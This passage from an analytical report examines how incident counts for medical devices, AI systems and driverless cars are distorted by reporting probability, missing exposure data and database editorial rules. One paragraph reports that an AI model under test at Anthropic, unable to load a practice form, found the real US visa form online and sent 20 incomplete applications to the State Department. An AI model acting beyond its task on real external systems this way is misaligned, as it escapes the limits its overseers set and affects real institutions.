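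"Comparable" slightly overstated the similarity between the two types. PRAETORIAN had too few patients to test for a difference in inappropriate shocks. Benz, Olde Nordkamp and colleagues pooled its data with those of ATLAS, a Canadian trial, in *Inappropriate Shocks From Subcutaneous vs Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*. The two trials had 1,342 patients combined. First inappropriate shocks occurred at a rate of 2.5 per 100 patient-years with the subcutaneous type and 1.5 with the transvenous type. The hazard ratio was 1.61, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.45.

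That is still the best estimate. Muhammad, Jamileh and colleagues use it in their October 2026 review, *Subcutaneous versus transvenous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, though they rate the certainty of the evidence on first shocks as low. They put the four-year risk at 9.6% with the subcutaneous device and 6.3% with the transvenous one, and warn against treating a result that is not statistically significant as proof that two devices are equivalent. The subcutaneous device therefore probably gives more inappropriate shocks, but far fewer than 17 times as many.

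#### How unequal the reporting must have been

A count divided by exposure still depends on the reporting probability, so the ratio of two devices' reported rates mixes a difference in harm with a difference in reporting:

ratio of reported rates = ratio of harm rates × ratio of reporting probabilities

For the defibrillators, the left-hand side is 3.5 ÷ 0.2, or 17.5. If the true shock rates were equal, a shock from a subcutaneous device would have to be about 17 times as likely to be reported to MAUDE as one from a transvenous device. The table repeats the calculation with the trial results.

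| Assumed ratio of true shock rates, subcutaneous to transvenous | Implied ratio of reporting probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (equal rates) | 17.5 |
| 1.43 (PRAETORIAN) | 12.2 |
| 1.61 (both trials pooled) | 10.9 |
| 2.45 (top of the pooled interval) | 7.1 |

These figures are rough. The 0.2% is rounded. The trials counted each patient's first shock, while MAUDE may hold several reports on one patient. The number of devices distributed is an imperfect measure of exposure because a recently implanted device has had little time to misfire. Many patients in the trials had older subcutaneous models than the one in the MAUDE comparison. But even if the true difference is at the top of the range the trials allow, the reporting probabilities still differ by a factor of seven.

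Monkhouse and colleagues' explanation is that doctors know how to deal with an inappropriate shock from a transvenous device and often do so without contacting the manufacturer. They are less sure what to do about the subcutaneous type, so they ask the manufacturer for help, and it then has to report the event. Company representatives also attend operations to remove subcutaneous devices, which makes those cases more likely to be reported. Doctors had removed the device in 29% of the subcutaneous reports and 19% of the transvenous ones.

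The causes of the shocks make this more plausible. McIntyre (2025), in *Inappropriate shock with subcutaneous ICD versus transvenous ICD*, gives the number of patients in the pooled trials whose first inappropriate shock had each cause:

| Cause of first inappropriate shock | Subcutaneous (673 patients) | Transvenous (669 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Device misread the heart's own signals | 29 | 2 |
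| Electrical interference or signals from other muscles | 16 | 2 |
| Fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers | 12 | 32 |

Most inappropriate shocks from the transvenous type followed a real disturbance in the patient's heart that did not call for a shock. A doctor may see this as a problem with the patient and prescribe a drug. In PRAETORIAN, doctors most often responded to an inappropriate shock by changing medication if the device was transvenous and by reprogramming the device if it was subcutaneous. A shock caused by the device misreading a normal heartbeat looks much more like a device fault, so it is more likely to lead to a device report.

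Monkhouse and colleagues also argue that MAUDE greatly overstates how often such events happen, because it contains only adverse events. That would be a good objection to a figure calculated as a share of reports, but Hauser and colleagues divided by all devices distributed, including those that never misfired. Duplicate reports could still inflate the result, but the larger error seems to be an undercount caused by the missing transvenous reports.

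### What a denominator cannot correct

The robot study supports Santoro's view that a count needs a denominator, but the defibrillator study shows that a denominator is not enough. The analysts compared devices from the same manufacturer, using the same database, four-year period and kind of event. The comparison still failed because a far smaller share of the transvenous shocks was reported to MAUDE.

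Following one device over time avoids this problem if reporting stays stable, so the steady rate of injuries and deaths with surgical robots is meaningful evidence, though not proof. The malfunction rate for the same robots is much less informative because the manufacturer changed what it reported partway through, and a more precise count of procedures would not have fixed that.

The trials revealed the missing transvenous shocks because researchers checked every patient for shocks, whether or not anyone had complained to the manufacturer. A more precise count of defibrillators would not have revealed them either. Registries, which record procedures as doctors carry them out, can provide similar information on a larger scale. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* gives a recent example. Among the MAUDE reports on one heart catheter, Farapulse, 15.6% mentioned blood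 or fluid collecting around the heart. In a registry of 17,642 patients treated with the same catheter at 106 centres, this kind of complication occurred in 0.36% of procedures.

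## What do FDA reports reveal about medical devices that contain AI?

Some medical devices contain AI, so their failures can count both as device events and as AI incidents. The FDA keeps a public list of these devices, which had 950 entries in August 2024 and has since passed 1,350. Most are radiology products, such as programs that help doctors read scans. Others include heart monitors, a glucose meter that works with a phone app and a system that guides surgeons' instruments. MAUDE's reports often don't show whether the AI was at fault, and many AI errors never lead to a report. These gaps limit how much MAUDE can improve on news reports as a source on AI harms, even though manufacturers have a legal duty to report serious failures.

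### What the reports describe

*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Most of the reports had little to do with AI. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266, usually because of faults such as a part that moved by itself or a scan that stopped halfway. An algorithm error was the main problem in only 25 reports.

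The main problem in 18 reports was how people used the device. Ten of those reports involved harm, compared with 33 of the other 248. In five cases, people having a heart attack got a "normal" result from a home heart monitor. The monitor had not malfunctioned, since it detects certain irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, but one of the five people delayed seeking help because of the result.

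A larger study, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), matched 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 with 943 reports. Two types of product, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a glucose meter, accounted for 63% of the reports. It also attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, which is hard to reconcile with its breakdown by product type, where the top four types make up 82%. By either figure, a handful of products account for most of the reports, so the total reflects those products more than medical AI in general.

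None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, which matters because an AI system can work well in one hospital and badly in another. About 32% had no event date, compared with 22% for devices overall, which makes it harder to compare the harms in a given year with how much the devices were used that year. Both reports filed as deaths involved users of the glucose meter, and neither gave any reason to blame the meter. In one injury report, HeartFlow, a service that calculates blood flow from heart scans, had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care. The company traced the error to a human analyst.

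A Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices from the FDA's list. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The AI may also have contributed to some of the problems described in the other reports, because a nurse who sees a wrong reading may not know whether the sensor or the algorithm produced it.

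Even when a report attributes a problem to the AI, the manufacturer may disagree. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that some of the other cases involved how data was displayed. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

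Reports about medical devices that contain AI are hard to find because the naming system for medical devices has no codes specific to AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Researchers have to search by device name, manufacturer or clearance number, and each method misses some reports and picks up some irrelevant ones. Published totals therefore differ partly because researchers searched in different ways.

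### A surgical navigation system before and after AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software, which could now identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate a path between two points.

TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received eight reports on it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters found that the agency had since received at least 100. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most allegedly after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after a major artery was damaged.

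Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies this. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is no credible evidence linking TruDi or its AI to any injury. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are not independent evidence of a fault in the system.

After the change, reports rose from just under three a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly a ninefold increase. If the harm rate stayed the same, changes in the number of operations and in the probability that a problem is reported must together account for the increase. For example, if surgeons used TruDi three times as often, each problem would also have to be three times as likely to be reported.

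Use of TruDi probably grew a great deal, because the period before it had AI includes its launch. The trade magazine MPO (2018) reported that surgeons at two facilities performed the first TruDi operations on April 16, 2018. When Acclarent recalled part of the system in September 2023, the recall affected 141 units in 29 states and Washington, DC, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023).

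That figure may not include every TruDi system, and it doesn't measure how often surgeons used each one. If surgeons used each of the 141 systems in one operation a week, 25 reports a year would be about 3.4 per 1,000 operations. At five operations a week, the rate would be about 0.7 per 1,000. There is no comparable figure for the years before AI, so even a good estimate for 2023 wouldn't be enough to tell whether the rate had changed.

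The recall also suggests a cause other than AI for some of the reports. When one version of the software was used with certain curettes (scraping instruments), the screen showed the instrument's tip in the wrong place. In its record of the recall, the FDA warned that this could lead to a leak of the fluid around the brain or damage to the base of the skull, and Reuters found reports of similar injuries. The FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change" and didn't mention AI. A new version of a program usually contains many changes, so comparing reports from before and after it can't isolate the effect of any one change.

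To interpret the rise, an analyst would need at least these figures:

- the number of TruDi operations in each year since 2018
- how many of them used the software with AI, and in how many the surgeon actually used the AI features
- how many were simple sinus operations and how many were riskier ones near the base of the skull

It would also help to know how often such injuries happen with a similar navigation system that doesn't use AI. Reporting could still have changed, since lawsuits can prompt reports and a new owner may handle complaints differently. The reports are a good reason to investigate TruDi, but they don't establish that AI made the operations more dangerous.

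### Why a wrong prediction is rarely an event

One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of its new technology. Any such target would complicate event reporting, because a single wrong answer is consistent with the program working as advertised. A diagnostic program sold as 90% accurate, for example, should be expected to be wrong in about one case in ten.

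The FDA's rules treat a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. No one can tell from that patient alone whether the program malfunctioned, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease. But if the program gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, its estimates are clearly wrong. This kind of error shows up only across many predictions, and a form that describes one event has no place to record it.

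A fall in accuracy is just as hard to detect from single cases. Suppose a hospital uses a program with 90% accuracy on 100 scans a week. It should expect about ten errors a week, but chance will usually put the number between 4 and 16. If accuracy falls to 85%, the expected number rises to 15, which is still within that range. Over 1,000 scans, the expected number rises from 100 to 150, well outside the usual range of about 81 to 119. The hospital would notice only if someone checked all 1,000 results against the correct diagnoses.

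Accuracy can fall without any change to the program. A model trained on patients in one place may do worse on patients elsewhere, or on patients in the same place a few years later. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored 0.63 in real use, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Its manufacturer had claimed scores of 0.73 to 0.83. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a program unhelpful may ignore it, in which case the manufacturer and the FDA may never hear about the problem.

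In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the consultancy Hardian Health takes a stricter view of single errors. It argues that reporting should be mandatory when a cancer detection program misses a cancer, even if the program is 95% accurate, because the patient could be seriously harmed. The existing rules partly support this view, since they require deaths and serious injuries to be reported even without a malfunction.

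For a missed cancer to be reported, someone would have to discover it, perhaps months later, and connect it to the AI program and not only to the radiologist who read the same scan. Even if every missed cancer were reported, analysts would still need to know how many patients with cancer the program had examined.

The FDA seems to recognise that event reports are not enough. On September 30, 2025, it asked for public comment on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

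### Whether few reports mean that AI devices are safe

Most AI devices have few reports or none, which some analysts have found reassuring. On its blog, the law firm Epstein Becker Green compared the average number of reports for AI devices with the average for all devices. Among all devices with at least one report in 2023, the mean was 230 reports and the median was 4, because a few devices had very large numbers of reports.

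For AI devices, the blog took the reports from about five years, divided them by five to get a yearly figure, and divided again by the number of devices the FDA had cleared in each category:

| Type of AI device | Reports in five years | Devices cleared | Reports per device per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose meters | 210 | 2 | 21 |
| Laboratory instruments that identify microbes | 83 | 2 | 8 |
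| Radiotherapy planning | 43 | 21 | 0.4 |

The post concluded that AI devices had a better record than devices in general and that there was no sign of a broad safety problem, but it calculated the averages it compared differently. The figures for all devices exclude those with no reports, which the post acknowledges makes the figures too high. The radiotherapy figure divides by every cleared device, including those with no reports. Dividing by five also treats a device cleared last year as if it had been in use for five years.

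Better averages would still not measure safety, because they divide reports by the number of products rather than by how often people use them. In an invented example, a glucose meter performs ten million tests a year and is the subject of 40 reports, while a scan-reading program examines 5,000 scans and is the subject of one. The meter has more reports but a lower rate, at 4 per million tests compared with 200 per million scans for the program.

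*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* makes a similar comparison. It found 489 reports, which involved 36 of 691 AI devices (5.2%), and describes this share as lower than for devices without AI. This shows only that people have reported problems with a smaller share of AI products. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports on stand-alone medical software among the 5.1 million for all devices from 2015 to 2019, but warns that such a small number needs careful interpretation.

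Hardian Health found no adverse event reports or recalls in ten categories of stand-alone AI software, covering 244 devices. They include programs that look for cancers, find fractures and move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Hardian Health considered three explanations: no one uses the devices, the devices never fail, or no one reports the failures. It rejected the first because American radiologists have adopted AI quickly and the second because even accurate programs make mistakes, leaving under-reporting as the remaining explanation.

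The argument is persuasive, though the zeros may not be exact. Babic and colleagues found two reports on programs that prioritise urgent scans, a category for which Hardian Health lists none. The first explanation may also be true of some products, since hospitals don't necessarily buy a device that the FDA has cleared.

As with surgical staplers, a company that reports more can look worse than its competitors. Hardian Health found 137 reports in HeartFlow's category and attributed many of them to HeartFlow reporting possible missed diagnoses that it found in its own reviews. Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers of the two products that dominate their data may simply be more diligent about reporting.

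Recalls offer a partial check on the reports. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. The paper counted each pairing of a recall number and a device separately, so one fault that affected several devices could count several times. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the figures.

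About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. This is a share of recalls, so it doesn't show that AI devices are twice as likely to be recalled. Many AI devices are also new, and a device that has been on the market for only a year can only have had an early recall. Lee and colleagues allowed for this in another analysis and estimated that manufacturers recall 3.4% of AI devices within one year and 8.2% within five. Early recalls therefore seem common among AI devices that have problems.

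In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for reports on 903 AI devices and found none for 826 of them. Yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of these, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. The search relied on device and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some reports, but an analyst who used the same search to judge safety would have found no sign of trouble with those 22 devices.

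## How do AI incidents reach a public database, and how does that differ from device reporting?

In August 2026 Australia's public broadcaster reported that an AI program transcribing a patient's appointment with a urologist had added a false claim about her use of psychedelic mushrooms. Five weeks later the story was on the AI Incident Database's front page as Incident 1695, because someone had submitted the article. Most entries in the two main AI databases start with a news story, whereas most device reports come from the manufacturer.

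### From a news story to an entry in AIID

Anyone can submit a source to AIID through a web form, but 123 named contributors made 84% of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted. Most of them send in incidents they happen to read about, though some also set up keyword alerts or search for cases. The contents of the database therefore depend a good deal on what these contributors read.

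An editor then decides whether the story belongs in the database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires the source to describe a specific event, an identifiable AI system and a harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. The editor also asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI doesn't have to be the main cause, and the editor doesn't investigate whether the allegation is true.

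The guide normally excludes service outages, laboratory demonstrations and false chatbot answers that no one acted on. It counts some near harms, such as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. But it usually doesn't count a case where a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked. So when a company improves its safeguards, some events that would have counted may no longer count.

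Next, the editor checks whether AIID already has the event. The editor would add a second newspaper article or a lawsuit about the Australian patient to the existing entry. If the same program invented drug use for another patient, the editor could give that case its own entry or file it as a variant, which is a new event with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced variants because they expected generative AI to make the curve of new incidents "vertical". The guide also lets editors create separate entries for a disinformation campaign and a single fake video within it if both are useful to people searching the archive. These rules suit an archive, but they make the total depend partly on editors' choices.

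AIID dates an entry by when the event happened, if the editor can find out, but may add it years later. In September 2026 it added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader system to track his estranged wife, though a local television station had covered his arrest in October 2022. The same month it added an October 2024 knife attack on three children in Zurich, after the indictment showed that the attacker had used ChatGPT in his planning. Whether the editors find a story late or the AI's role emerges late, the delay makes the count for recent years too low, as late reports do in MAUDE.

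### How AIM collects its entries

AIM does the same job with little human involvement. The OECD's methodology page describes the steps it has used since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening and passes on the groups that mention AI.
2. A small language model throws out groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
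3. The models classify the individual articles too, and the most common label among them decides how AIM labels the event.
4. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in AIM, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

About 1,000 groups of articles go through this process each day. The page says about 10 pass in one place and 30 in another, and AIM's growth in late 2026 fits the higher figure. Because so few groups are real cases, small errors matter. If the models wrongly accepted just 1% of the irrelevant groups, they would add about ten false entries a day, a third of the total.

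AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A death, the family's lawsuit a few months later and the trial the following year could therefore become three entries, while AIID's rules would allow only one. Court cases about chatbots and suicide produce this kind of coverage, so AIM's count can rise because old cases move through the courts.

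In November 2024, the OECD also replaced its older machine-learning techniques with language models. It set out to re-sort the earlier entries in the same way. Until that work is complete, any comparison of incident counts from before and after the switch partly reflects the change of method.

### How many harms one entry stands for

Mengesha and colleagues tested both databases by searching for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They counted each such conversation as one harm. For AIID, a language model selected the matching entries and estimated how many harms each one covered. For AIM, the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the matches.

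| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Harms those AIID entries stood for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases left in AIM after the clean-up | 1 | 3 |

Depending on the row, the problem grew threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or at least 5,000-fold in a year.

Of the 12 AIID entries for 2025, six concerned individual people. Three were safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers, which the current guide would normally exclude if no one was hurt. The other three were general accounts, consisting of a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a review of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The OpenAI statement and the review account for almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. The upper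 figure is 11 times the lower because it is unclear how many conversations a few sentences of text represent.

AIM had more than six times as many matching entries as AIID for 2025 but only half as many individual cases, so the larger database doesn't necessarily record more harms. The researchers searched the two databases differently, so this doesn't prove that AIID is more complete. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded harms as a lower bound because so many go unreported, and their own estimate, based on published usage figures, is in the millions of conversations a year.

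Entries on other subjects can also cover many people or events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. AIID has one entry for all the families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. Another entry covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which grades AIID's entries by the number of people affected, has a category for incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk.

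Splitting such entries would not always help. Paeth and colleagues point out that no one knows exactly when the Dutch algorithm came into use or when the harm to the families ended. If a recommendation system spreads election lies to millions of people, it may harm society even though no one can identify any injured person. An analyst could count that entry as one harm, millions or none.

### Which harms get through

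Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The reporting probability is the chance that an incident passes all six.

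Because these chances multiply, small changes at several filters can raise the count a lot. As an invented example, suppose half of the harms that reach each filter pass it, so about 1.6% of all harms end up in the database. If each filter let through 55% instead, the share would rise to 2.8%. The count would then go up by 77% with no change in harm or use, which is more than AIID's actual growth of 55% from 2024 to 2025.

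Sudden, shocking events are more likely to pass the filters, especially if they involve a famous product and an English-speaking victim. If a chatbot says something outrageous to an American user and the exchange goes viral, the incident will probably be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring program that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The victims may never learn why they were refused a loan, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the program.

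The AI Incident Database's early search methods reinforced this bias. According to the database's account of its history, contributors searched Google for related cases and opened promising links from the first three pages of results. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to look for local and non-English sources, and warn researchers that a country or industry without entries may still have incidents. They also warn against presenting the counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible exposure figure and an account of coverage bias. The FDA gives a similar warning about MAUDE.

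This bias in coverage also shifts over time, because journalists' interests change. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and finds that some, such as synthetic media or child safety, attract a growing or fluctuating share of coverage while the share of others falls. It presents these as patterns of media attention, which is the safest reading. Researchers can check AIID's coverage of driverless cars against official crash reports, but most AI harms have no official record.

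### Why companies hold back

The companies that make and run AI systems could give the databases far more information than journalists can, but they seldom do. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that both developers and users report too little.

McGregor blames liability law. To win damages, a plaintiff has to show that a harm occurred, and courts can force a company to hand over its internal documents. A record of what an AI system did wrong, whom it hurt and why would therefore help the plaintiff's lawyers as well as engineers trying to prevent a repeat. The legal risk became more concrete in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

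McGregor says many companies collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve a similar purpose to incident records but avoid the words "harm" and "incident". He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That might make products safer, but it wouldn't give the public a count of incidents. He also thinks companies overlook that incident records are the best way to support their claim that AI is getting safer.

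Company filings don't fill the gap. For Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, the authors started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238. They then looked for each incident in the annual, quarterly and special reports that the company filed with the US financial regulator over the next 12 months:

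- 4 incidents could be identified in the filings
- 3 more appeared only through a related lawsuit or investigation
- 278 had nothing more specific than a general warning about the same kind of technology or harm
- 22 had no related language at all

On a second look, the researchers moved one of the three legal cases into the first group, bringing that group to five. Most of the incidents that companies did discuss had cost them money or led to formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless-car company, Cruise.

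This is weaker evidence of concealment than it may seem. US companies have to tell investors about things that matter to the value of their shares, and a chatbot's mistake may not matter much to Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla say their results don't imply that any company broke the law. They also left out press releases and company blogs, where some of the incidents may have appeared. Since every incident in the study was already in AIID, the results can't show how many others the companies know about.

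In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, couldn't load it, and found the real one online. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Without that report, a journalist would have had little chance of finding the story.

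Liability can't fully explain companies' silence, though. Medical device makers also face lawsuits over their products, yet they file most of the reports in MAUDE because the law requires it. This legal duty produces reports but doesn't remove the incentive to say little, since some reports arrive late, in the wrong category or bundled together.

### AI incidents and device reports compared

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdog groups. MAUDE combines mandatory and voluntary reports. AIID and AIM depend mainly on journalists. The table compares all three on the points that affect a count or a rate.

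| | MAUDE | AIID and AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events | None to either database; some laws require reports to governments in narrow cases |
| Who reports | Mostly manufacturers | Journalists, whose stories reach AIID through contributors and AIM through software |
| What counts as an event | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | An alleged harm or near harm in AIID; a harm in AIM, which lists possible future harms as hazards |
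| Which product was involved | Usually clear, since the manufacturer files the report | Often unclear or unknown |
| Changes to the product | Hardware is fairly stable, but software can change | A system can change greatly while keeping its name |
| Proof of cause | Reasonable suspicion is enough, and the manufacturer sometimes examines the device | Published allegations are enough, and the databases examine nothing |
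| Deliberate misuse | Rarely an issue | Common, as in deepfake fraud |
| Who holds records of use | Manufacturers know sales and hospitals know procedures | The company that runs a service; often no one for models that people run themselves |

AI incident entries contain much less product information than device reports. Of the 1,389 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla began with, 398 named only individuals or general groups such as scammers, with no identifiable company. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess the developer from a fake video's style or a product's popularity. This keeps guesses out of the entries, but an analyst can't calculate a product's incident rate if many of the harms aren't linked to a product. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a system from 2022 may have little in common with the one sold under the same name in 2026. The surgical navigation system TruDi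 raised the same difficulty when its maker added AI, but a chatbot may change several times in a year.

MAUDE and AIID both accept events on suspicion, without proof that the device or AI system caused them. A manufacturer can at least examine a broken stapler, though it often doesn't. Paeth and colleagues argue that some facts about AI incidents would be unavailable even if reporting were mandatory, because the operator may not have kept the necessary logs and no one can observe what would have happened without the AI.

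#### What makes the AI problem harder

The lack of a general duty to report probably matters most. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement for developers to tell the public about dangerous behaviour by their models. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but according to Hoefer an official was still designing the disclosure process.

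Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports a proposal for a national AI incident database by the Future Society, a non-profit group, and cites the FDA's tracking of device failures as an example. A duty to report would bring in many events that journalists never hear about. The count would also jump when the duty took effect, as it did for Medtronic's staples when the company lost its exemption, so analysts would have to start a new series from that date.

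A reporting duty would help less with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer may know how many times people downloaded a model, but one download could lead to no use or to millions of fake images. Medical devices have no close equivalent, because hospitals can't make unlimited copies of a device without the manufacturer knowing.

When criminals use AI, both the number of harmful incidents and the number of attempts are hard to find. Mengesha and colleagues write that "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". To calculate how often deepfake scams succeed, an analyst would need the number of attempts, including those that the victim ignored. Scammers don't publish their failed attempts, whereas surgeons keep records of operations that go well. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake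 scams, they couldn't say whether either was becoming more harmful relative to exposure.

#### What could make it easier

Many people use AI through hosted services such as ChatGPT, which run on the provider's own computers. The provider can count conversations, record which version of the model answered and break the figures down by country or type of user. A stapler manufacturer, by contrast, knows how many staplers it sold but doesn't see how often each one is fired. AI providers may therefore already have the kind of exposure figures that medical device researchers had to estimate from graphs and recall notices, even if the public can't see them.

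The provider can also search a sample of conversations for signs of harm. This would be active surveillance, in which investigators look for harms in the records of a known group of users. It can find events that no one reported, as the defibrillator trials did when researchers checked every patient for shocks. OpenAI's statement about suicidal thinking drew on this kind of information and covered users who had never spoken to a journalist or a lawyer, but AIID recorded the statement as one entry.

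Logs show what the chatbot said, but usually not what the person did afterward. When a provider searches its logs for harm, it also creates a written record that, according to McGregor, its lawyers would rather not have.

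## What do driverless cars show, where the miles are known?

Driverless cars come closer than any other AI product to having both numbers needed to calculate a harm rate. Their operators in the United States must report crashes to regulators, so the count doesn't depend on journalists hearing about each crash. Distance is a natural measure of exposure, because a car can crash on any mile it drives. Santoro calls driverless cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem "largely does not exist".

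Regulators collect data on driverless car crashes but on only some of the miles driven. Most of the remaining miles are known because one company, Waymo, chooses to publish them.

### Who has to report crashes, and who has to report miles

Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads have had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about any collision that causes injury or property damage, however slight. They have also had to report each year how far their test cars drove themselves. But the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that these yearly reports don't cover cars running under a deployment permit, which lets a company operate commercially. The state's total therefore stops including a robotaxi service's miles when the service moves from testing to commercial operation.

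The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has had a crash-reporting order since 2021. A company must report a serious crash within five days if its automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. A crash counts as serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Companies report many less serious crashes monthly.

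NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the published crash counts are not adjusted for exposure.

The federal reports also share some of MAUDE's faults. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 separate incidents. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, such as when another car bumps a stationary robotaxi and does less than $1,000 of damage, so a fall in reports after that date wouldn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

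California is closing its gap in mileage reporting. The state finalised rules on April 28, 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The rules require companies to report miles, and the draft applied this requirement to both testing and deployment.

### An incident database against the official count

Because California has an official count of autonomous vehicle collisions, researchers can check how well a database built from news stories tracks it. Abraham and colleagues compared 75 AIID incidents involving autonomous vehicles, dated July 2014 to February 2025, with the DMV's collision reports from January 2019 on. They say the two datasets overlap for 85 months, but their dates span only 74. AIID recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded as many as 22 collisions.

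The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Shifting AIID's series by two months, to allow for slow press coverage, raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

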